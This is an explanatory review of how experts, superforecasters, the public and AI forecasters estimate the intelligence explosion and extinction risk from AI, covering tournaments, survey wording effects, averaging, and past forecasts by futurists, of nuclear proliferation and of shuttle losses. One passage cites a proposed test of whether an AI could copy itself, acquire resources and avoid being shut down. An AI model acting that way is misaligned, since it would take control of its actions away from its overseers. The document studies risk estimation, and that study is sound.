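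Asking the most accurate forecasters therefore can't settle the disagreement. But the result doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions. By MacKay's reckoning, 38 questions are too few to rank forecasters of similar ability, so luck could easily hide a real connection. The questions also rewarded people for expecting little to change. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the unlikely events didn't happen.

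AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. The specialists were closer, but one event isn't enough to show which group's small probabilities are better in general. If each group gave its figure to every event in a long series of similar ones, the superforecasters would have the better logarithmic score as long as fewer than about one event in 21 happened.

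Tournaments also have difficulty scoring questions about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) distinguishes these from events with a scheduled date, such as elections. "Will there be an intelligence explosion by 2050?" can resolve as "yes" next year but as "no" only in 2050. If a tournament ranked people in 2030 on the questions resolved by then, this one would count only if the explosion had already happened, so a forecaster who wanted to win in 2030 would do best to say 100%. The public makes a similar mistake when it pays attention to forecasters only after a disaster, as it did after the financial crisis of 2008, because this favors forecasters who always predict disaster.

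### AI forecasters

AI systems have also become fairly good at forecasting short-range questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, while superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). In a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, a system built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet finished 33rd in a field of 1,130 people. A fairer comparison is with the 54 most active participants, among whom it also finished 33rd.

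Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cautions that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that those skew towards the shortest horizons. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the same limitation applies to human tournaments.

Researchers often test AI systems on past questions to avoid waiting for outcomes. But Paleka and colleagues show that a question's presence in such a test can give away the answer. If a test held in 2025 asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be "yes", because a "no" couldn't be known until 2036. An AI system's training data may also include human forecasts of the same events. If it included decades of human estimates for the singularity, the system's own estimate is not independent of them.

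When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can win a tournament by gambling on that event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 American election, whose result affected many questions about 2025. An AI system that assumed one candidate would win had a good chance of ranking first, but also a good chance of failing badly. A tournament about technology in the 2030s would have the same weakness, because most of its answers would depend on whether AI research had sped up dramatically.

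AI systems have an advantage for studying small probabilities because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. That could produce the long records needed to tell 1% from 0.1%, at least for events that resolve within months. But the organisers would need extremely reliable judges of the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues cite an automated method that got 1% to 5% of outcomes wrong. If judges recorded even 1% of outcomes incorrectly, events with a true chance of 0.1% would appear to happen about 1.1% of the time, and a forecaster who had given them a 1% chance, ten times too high, would look almost perfectly calibrated.

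## Expert surveys: how the question changes the answer

Nobody can yet score forecasts of the singularity, so researchers often collect experts' opinions. The results depend on which experts they recruit, how they define the event, and whether they ask for a percentage, a year or odds. In one survey of the public, changing the answer format and examples lowered the median estimate by a factor of more than half a million.

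### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with unusual care from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or threats to humanity in general. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists. Those numbers appear to be swapped, because the summary's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI.

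The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with a team from their own group, then joined mixed teams of superforecasters and specialists, and finally read the arguments of another team. They could revise their forecasts along the way, and the institute gave prizes for good written explanations.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, since some questions won't resolve until 2100. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would say and scored well if those predictions were close.

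These are the median answers about AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The specialists' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times as high, although the difference is only 0.02 percentage points. The two groups therefore disagree more about the near future if their answers are compared by ratio, but more about the distant future if they are compared by subtraction.

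These results are easy to misquote. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, did so from memory in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He gave 6% and 1% as the chances of extinction from AI, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause.

The specialists' 3% also comes from only 29 people. The five AI specialists who did best at reciprocal scoring had a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth as high. Hadshar gives a good reason to be cautious about preferring their figure on the basis of those scores. Superforecasters scored better than specialists overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may have known what their friends would say.

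### Who answers

Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* raise two concerns about the specialists. About 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange ideas seriously. About 42% of the specialists, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had also attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. The specialists weren't necessarily wrong, but their median may not be typical of AI researchers.

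Other samples produce far higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, their median probability was 70%. These people had chosen to attend, and they were also asked a different question, about the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded. Someone who expected governments to intervene could answer 70% and still think the overall risk was low.

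### Why debate changed so little

Karger and colleagues say the tournament's failure to change minds would be puzzling if participants had methodically weighed faint clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

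Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, they described anonymous teammates, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for replies. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the main arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, split with a dozen other questions, wasn't long enough to absorb them.

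*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller study in which the institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute chose 11 sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, nine of whom were superforecasters. It also chose 11 concerned participants whom it expected to give more than 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

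The two groups spent eight weeks on the main question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views.

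| Group | Time | Mean | Median | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Start | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| | End | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 28.4% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| | End | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but the discussions don't fully explain the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk so seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the study began.

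The institute picked people for their disagreement, so the 250-fold gap at the start also doesn't measure how much experts disagree in general. The study does show that people can understand each other's arguments fairly well, spend weeks discussing them and still not agree. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have worked where 50 or 100 hadn't.

### What the two groups disagreed about

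Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the groups about related events, and some of the disagreement disappeared:

| Event | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final answers) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI has at least one of several severe effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
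| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |

The severe effects in the third row include extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group's probability of existential catastrophe this century is 167 times the sceptics', but its probability of the wider set of harms over 1,000 years is only a third higher. A newspaper could therefore report that the groups disagree enormously about the danger or that they largely agree, depending on which row it used.

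Much of the dispute concerns timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. But timing doesn't explain the whole dispute, because both groups expected powerful AI by 2100 and their probabilities that it would kill most people by then still differed by a factor of 32. The sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and society would probably respond well to the danger. They also doubted that AI systems would commonly develop goals that led to extinction.

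The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived. After eight weeks of discussion, the groups still hadn't settled which of these reference classes was right.

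The participants then worked with the researchers to find short-term questions whose answers would bring their views closer, and came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the pair of participants used for this measurement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

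That small expected change can hide a large possible one. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The question looks almost uninformative to them beforehand because the tenfold rise is weighted by that 1% chance, but a yes would be very informative.

Another good predictor of whether people would change their minds was whether others in their own group had. The researchers think the more likely reason is that participants would see a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. Even so, a survey of 11 people who follow each other's opinions doesn't provide 11 independent pieces of evidence.

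### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed the public, and found that a change in how it asked the question mattered far more than the debates had. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including these:

- a coin landing tails: 1 in 2
- dying from lightning at some point in one's life: 1 in 300,000
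- a random newborn becoming American president: 1 in 10 million.

It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians were:

| Event by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as 1 in X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People often describe the difference as six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, which is slightly too high but close enough.

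The smaller figures may not reflect what people actually believe. They imply that human extinction by 2100 is less likely than a given newborn becoming president. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The odds the public gave for extinction from all causes are about 650 times lower.

Most people probably thought extinction was unlikely but had no particular probability in mind, so they chose an answer that looked small on the scale in front of them. People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. A 1-in-X question has no such minimum, and the examples suggested that rare events have an X in the hundreds of thousands or millions.

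The survey changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. Researchers could separate them by giving one group the same rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group 1-in-X questions with only everyday examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

Other research suggests that the format alone has some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", and "5 in 100" as riskier than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to describe a risk as small might pick a lower probability when answering in odds. That fits the direction of the survey result, but it can hardly explain a 600,000-fold difference.

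The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. So the public may have had a fairly stable view of AI's share of the danger, even though its view of the total danger was unstable.

### Would experts change their answers too?

The institute tested only the public in this way, and the effect would probably be smaller among specialists and superforecasters. Many specialists had thought about AI risk for years and already had an opinion. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, and their median of 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 shows that many of them give answers far below 1% even when they answer in percentages.

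But a much smaller effect would still matter. If answering in odds made the specialists' estimates only ten times lower, their 3% median for 2100 would become 0.3%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Karger himself told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

The institute has made this a research priority. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* divides the work into measuring how well people handle small probabilities and finding ways of asking that reduce their errors. One promising approach is to ask a specialist whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than a rare event of known frequency, then check whether her percentage agrees.

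A simpler precaution is to use both formats, as *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends to people who publish risks. Someone who writes 2% and then sees it as "1 in 50" may realise that she meant something much smaller. Format probably matters less for forecasts in the middle of the scale. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 30% chance by 2050 is unlikely to say 1 in 3 million when asked again in the "1 in X" format, but someone who gives it 1% by 2028 might.

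### Tasks or occupations

Surveys about when something will happen have similar problems. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will match people. In the first survey, conducted in 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the group asked some researchers about tasks and others about occupations.

In the task version, respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the occupation version, they estimate when machines could be built to do every job better and more cheaply. Since a job consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the date for jobs shouldn't be later than the date for tasks.

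Researchers gave much later dates when asked when machines could do all jobs than when asked about all tasks, though the two questions are nearly the same. In 2016, their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks within about 45 years, but all jobs only within about 120. AI Impacts found the same pattern in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, where the 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs, a difference of 69 years. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted a year before, and ChatGPT was released between the two.

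Perhaps respondents asked about jobs picture surgeons, judges and priests and imagine how long each would take to replace, while those asked about "every task" think of something more abstract. Respondents asked about jobs may also think of customers and laws that would keep people employed, although the question asks only what machines could do. Whatever the reason, a date from such a survey should be quoted with the exact question. Both dates from 2023 also reflect the AI of that year, so they shouldn't be quoted as what researchers think now.

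### Fixing the year or the probability

AI Impacts also varied how researchers expressed their uncertainty. It asked some researchers fixed-probability questions, such as "In which year will the chance reach 50%?", and others fixed-year questions, such as "What is the chance within 40 years?"

A fixed-probability question asks how many years it will take for the probability that the event has happened to reach 50%. A fixed-year question asks for the probability that the event will happen within 40 years. An expert who answers "40 years" to the first question must answer "50%" to the second to be consistent.

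Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2017 that researchers gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task. Those who were asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. If the event has the same chance of happening every year, a 30% chance within 40 years means that

0.7^(t/40) = 0.5

and t is about 78 years. The fixed-year question therefore made the halfway date almost twice as distant, although the exact figure depends on the shape of the curve.

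*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports this effect in all its prediction questions and notes that earlier research gave no clear guidance on which version is more accurate. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* has since compared the two approaches using simulations and data from 1,147 people, and found some evidence that fixed-probability questions identify skilled forecasters more reliably. That would help someone recruiting a panel, but it doesn't establish which approach gives more accurate dates for human-level AI.

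Researchers can ask each respondent both questions and point out any contradiction, so that the respondent can decide which answer they mean. If researchers put each question to a different group, as AI Impacts did, they can at least publish the two sets of answers separately before combining them.

### What a conditional date leaves out

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median year, 2050, is easy to misread because it applies only if that happens.

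"Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition. A person who holds both median views gives AGI by 2050 a probability of

0.8 × 50% = 40%

so she thinks it probably won't have arrived by then. For her overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, which happens some time after 2050. (This treats two medians as one person's opinions, so it is only an approximation of what the panel believes.)

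The same date is compatible with much more sceptical views:

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it arrives by then | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2050 | 50% |
| 80% | 2050 | 40% |
| 30% | 2050 | 15% |
| 10% | 2050 | 5% |

A median year also doesn't show how likely the event is to come early. Suppose two experts both give the 80% chance and the median of 2050, but one thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by 2035 if it arrives this century, and the other thinks 30%. Their overall chances of AGI by 2035 are 4% and 24%. A government planning for the next decade would care more about that difference than about the median. The panel's question was also about AGI, not an intelligence explosion.

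Risk estimates also depend on what the question assumes. Hadshar reports that after the persuasion tournament, the institute asked participants how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1%, compared with 0.225% for their earlier forecasts of extinction caused by AI. For the AI specialists, the figures were 6% and 2%. The later question covered extinction from any cause, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the increase probably comes from assuming that AGI arrives.

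### Averages that one person decides

When answers differ by several orders of magnitude, the mean depends almost entirely on the highest ones. In the adversarial collaboration, the 11 sceptics' first estimates had a mean of 0.54%, and one person's estimate of 3% accounted for about half of that mean. If the lowest estimate, 0.0000001%, had been a thousand times higher, the mean would still have rounded to 0.54%.

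The median has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how extreme the other answers are. If nine people say 0.001% and the tenth says 20%, the median is 0.001% and the mean is about 2%. The mean may still be the better guide to a decision, but readers should know that nearly all of it comes from one person's answer, because the obvious next step is to ask her what she knows.

The geometric mean is a compromise between high and low answers, but a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 tournament participants put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly 0. Some of them may have rounded down a tiny number, and others may have thought extinction from AI impossible. An analyst who uses the geometric mean has to replace those zeros with some small number, and that choice can affect the result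 more than most participants' answers do.

Combining estimates from two camps can also produce a figure that no participant gave. In the adversarial collaboration, all the sceptics started at 3% or below and all the concerned participants at 4% or above. The median of all 22 estimates was therefore 3.5%, while the mean was about 14.5%. Both figures also depend on the institute's decision to recruit equal numbers from each side.

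Reporting the spread avoids most of these problems. For each group, a survey can give the median, the range that contains the middle half of the answers, the highest and lowest answers, and the number of people who said zero. If the answers cover many orders of magnitude, a chart needs a logarithmic scale, on which 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally far apart. On an ordinary scale, everyone who answered below 1% seems to agree. That would be misleading for the tournament's superforecasters, whose highest estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate.

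A confidence interval around the median can't replace this information, because it shows how precisely the survey estimated the median, not how far apart the participants were or how unsure each of them felt. The tournament's 95% intervals for each group's median estimate of total extinction risk were quite narrow, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends. With enough participants, such an interval could become very narrow even if nobody knew anything about the subject.

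Even the full spread of answers doesn't show how much evidence each expert thinks she has, so Lohn, in a brief for CSET, proposes that experts also give a Belief and a Plausibility.

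## How past forecasts of rare and transformative events turned out

Forecasts whose deadlines have passed offer some check on which experts are right. Few singularity forecasts have reached their deadlines, but there are longer records of forecasts about nuclear proliferation, borders, rockets and reactors. Forecasts were usually less accurate the further away their deadlines were, though how quickly accuracy fell varied widely by subject. Many forecasters worded their claims too loosely for anyone to score them.

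### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1965, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. How wrong he was depends on the probability he meant. His Brier score would be 0.30 if he meant 55%, only slightly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, but 0.90 if he meant 95%. His other claim, that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow such a machine, is still untested.

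Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes an earlier guess by I. J. Good, offered "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978 at a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He gave a margin of error for the cost but not for the year. His 1965 forecast also failed, but it was better because it gave a deadline and at least a rough probability.

In a March 1993 essay, Vinge gave two deadlines for greater-than-human intelligence. He first wrote that he believed it would arrive "during the next thirty years", which means by March 2023. He then noted a complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years, and added, to be more specific, that he'd be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. A grader would probably mark the first forecast wrong. The second was right about 2005, and its 2030 deadline hasn't passed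 yet.

Even before its deadline, a forecast can become less likely to come true as time passes without the event. Suppose Vinge had meant a 90% chance spread evenly over 2005 to 2030, and a 10% chance of later or never. With about four of the 26 years left, about 14 of the 90 percentage points remain, along with the 10 for later or never. The chance that the event arrives by 2030 is therefore 14/24, or 58%, before accounting for anything people have learned about AI since the forecast.

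Vinge's forecast may be hard to judge in 2030. He allowed for four routes to the singularity, including computer networks that "wake up" and people so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he added that the transition might take years and that even its beginning and end might be "a matter of debate". To his credit, he had also said that if the singularity wasn't coming, he expected improvements in computer hardware to level off in the early 2000s because designers couldn't automate such complex work. Processor clock speeds did stall around then, but total computing power kept growing.

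Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known forecaster of the singularity, made a firmer forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he wrote "I set the date for the Singularity" and named 2045, with no margin or probability, though an archived encyclopedia article, *Technological singularity*, gives his date as "around 2045".

Kurzweil's nearer prediction, which he calls "key (and consistent)", is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge holds a typed conversation and decides whether the other party is human. Alan Turing expected machines to fool about 30% of judges by 2000, after five minutes of questions, but they didn't. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in conversations of that length. Kurzweil has a public bet on his prediction, but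 its rules require two-hour interviews, so passing Turing's five-minute version isn't enough to win it.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the largest early review of such forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year so he could compare them.

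Experts made 62 of the 95 predictions of human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala examined. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart, and 21 of them (34%) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Among non-experts, 13 of 33 (39%) fell in the same range. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespans they could estimate chose a date within five years of their own expected death.

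They conclude that expertise does not visibly improve predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. They had expected this from research on expertise, which finds that people become good at judgements when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right. People predicting the date of human-level AI can do neither. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) later reached a similar view from case studies and found that experts were generally overconfident.

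The review has limits, some of which its authors state. When someone gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint, and he did not adjust dates for whether they referred to partial AI or superintelligence. He also had to interpret phrases such as "during this century". People who publish a date may also differ from those who don't.

More importantly, "about 20 years away" isn't necessarily a mistake just because people keep saying it. If an event has a steady 3.4% chance of happening each year, the median wait is always 20 years, since

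0.966^20 = 0.5

A well-informed forecaster in 1960 and another in 1980 could both have given an even chance of human-level AI within 20 years. Across many separate events, about half of such forecasts should come true. All 15 forecasts failed, but they aren't separate tests, because the absence of human-level AI by 2012 refuted them all. The record is good evidence against anyone who was nearly certain of an early date, but weaker evidence against someone who gave it an even chance.

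### What makes a forecast markable

In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for a study that scored many varied forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found none without serious problems. He also commissioned one, but advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

The trouble starts with the wording. These are some of the forecasts he collected:

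| Made in | Forecast | Can anyone mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Carbon dioxide will reach 380 parts per million by 2000 | Yes |
| 1980 | World population will be 6.35 billion in 2000 | Yes |
| 1980 | 400 cities will have more than a million people in 2000 | Only with guesswork, since sources are incomplete and a "city" has no fixed borders |
| 1964 | "Reliable" weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988 | No, because it doesn't say how accurate "reliable" is |
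| 1964 | Automation will have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in 2000 | No, because a chess computer might count or might not |

The first two forecasts were slightly wrong. The actual figures were about 370 parts per million and 6.1 billion people. Scoring forecasts only as true or false treats these two the same as a forecast that was far off.

Even forecasts that can be scored as right or wrong rarely come with a probability. Without one, it is hard to judge a forecaster whose predictions come true half the time, which is a very good result if they gave each prediction a 50% chance but a very bad one if they gave each 90%. Muehlhauser adds that few studies compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the existing trend, and that the sponsors of even the most famous forecasting exercises seem never to have checked the results.

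### Marking the futurists

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction rather than for accurate predictions. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. Most of the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead.

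The programmer Dan Luu did the same for people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much gloomier conclusion. For contrast, he added some forecasters he remembered as good, which he admits is a biased way to choose them.

| Forecaster | Share marked correct | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | About half | Arb |
| Clarke | About half | Arb |
| Heinlein | About 35% | Arb |
| Kurzweil | 86% | Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur |
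| Kurzweil | 7% | Luu |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | 10% | Luu |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Luu |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 50% | Luu |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | Luu |

The two figures for Kurzweil come from the same list of predictions. Diamandis repeats a claim that 115 of 147 were correct and another 12 were off by only a year or two. Luu checked the list as it stood when Diamandis wrote and found almost none of them true. A gap that wide reflects the graders' judgment, and how much room the wording left for it, more than Kurzweil's accuracy. Marks on single predictions are also disputed. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, and Yuri Gagarin was in orbit twelve years later. A commenter under Karnofsky's post objects that Arb marked this prediction wrong.

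Caplan's perfect score should be interpreted carefully too, because he mostly bets against other people's bold claims, and forecasters who usually say "no" tend to have high hit rates. Karnofsky therefore also considers how hard each prediction was. He thinks Asimov's record is impressive and Heinlein's is poor, but says this is a judgement call.

Luu's explanation of the failures is more useful than his percentages. He found that the worst forecasters applied one big idea to everything and didn't study their earlier errors. Kurzweil's idea is that technological progress accelerates. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually, so that people's remaining lifespans would stop shrinking. According to Luu, the real annual increase was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.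 By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, a delay of 18 years when only 15 had passed. A predicted date that moves back faster than time passes is a bad sign, because a forecaster who learned from each delay would eventually stop making errors in the same direction.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) avoid most of these problems in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, which revisits forecasts that Tetlock gathered in 1988 and 1997. Each forecast had a numerical probability, a deadline and a fairly clear test. Forecasters estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated how likely various national borders were to change.

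The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, but not so slowly that "no change" would always be right. They compared people's Brier scores with a rule that always gives the true base rate. The rule has an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known that rate beforehand. Lower is better:

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Base-rate rule | Specialists | Other forecasters |
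|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew as people forecast further ahead, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. On borders, people were a third better than the base-rate rule at 5 years but only about a tenth better at 25, and specialists had no advantage. On nuclear weapons, specialists' error was still half the rule's at 25 years. They had given an average chance of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't.

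When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters, so they were not simply predicting trouble everywhere. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. On 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and other forecasters 0.89.

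Some people can forecast some questions 25 years ahead, but the sample is small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including eleven. The nuclear result also rests on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. All three already had known weapons programmes, and India had exploded a device in 1974. Forecasting an intelligence explosion is a different task, because the forecaster has to judge whether a process will start, not whether one already under way will finish.

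The study also provides no evidence about very small probabilities. Its scale had steps of 10 percentage points, and people were instructed to round anything below 5% down to zero. Zero made up 65% of all answers.

The same people also forecast nuclear war, which is closer to the singularity because it had never happened between nuclear powers. On average, the specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years and the others 18%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated the scores for an imaginary history with a nuclear war before 2007, in which the specialists had a worse logarithmic penalty, 3.21 against 2.63. The ranking therefore depends entirely on whether one event happened. If the real risk was high and war was avoided by luck, the specialists were the worse judges despite their better scores, and the record can't show whether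 this was the case.

In shorter forecasts, accuracy also declined with time for some forecasters and persisted for others. Muehlhauser reproduces unpublished results from the Good Judgment Project, in which ordinary participants did little better than chance about a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance that early, and roughly as well as they did four months before closing. Applying these results to forecasts made decades ahead would be a guess.

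### Shuttles and reactors

Engineers have estimated the probability of rare disasters for decades, and some of those estimates can now be compared with what happened. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. In his appendix to the official report, he wrote that working engineers put the probability near 1 in 100 and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

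The shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003. If each flight carried the stated risk, the chance of losing at least two was:

| Risk per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 39% |

Data can quickly overturn a tiny probability that is badly wrong. An observer who began 99% sure of the managers' figure and gave the engineers' figure the other 1% would have become 90% sure that the engineers were right after the first loss, on the 25th flight.

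Two losses in 135 flights are too few to show that 1 in 100 was exactly right, since they are compatible with any constant risk from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 (95% confidence interval). NASA analysts later estimated that the risk fell greatly over the program, from around 1 in 10 on the earliest flights. Feynman also collected the engineers' estimates after the accident, so hindsight may have raised them.

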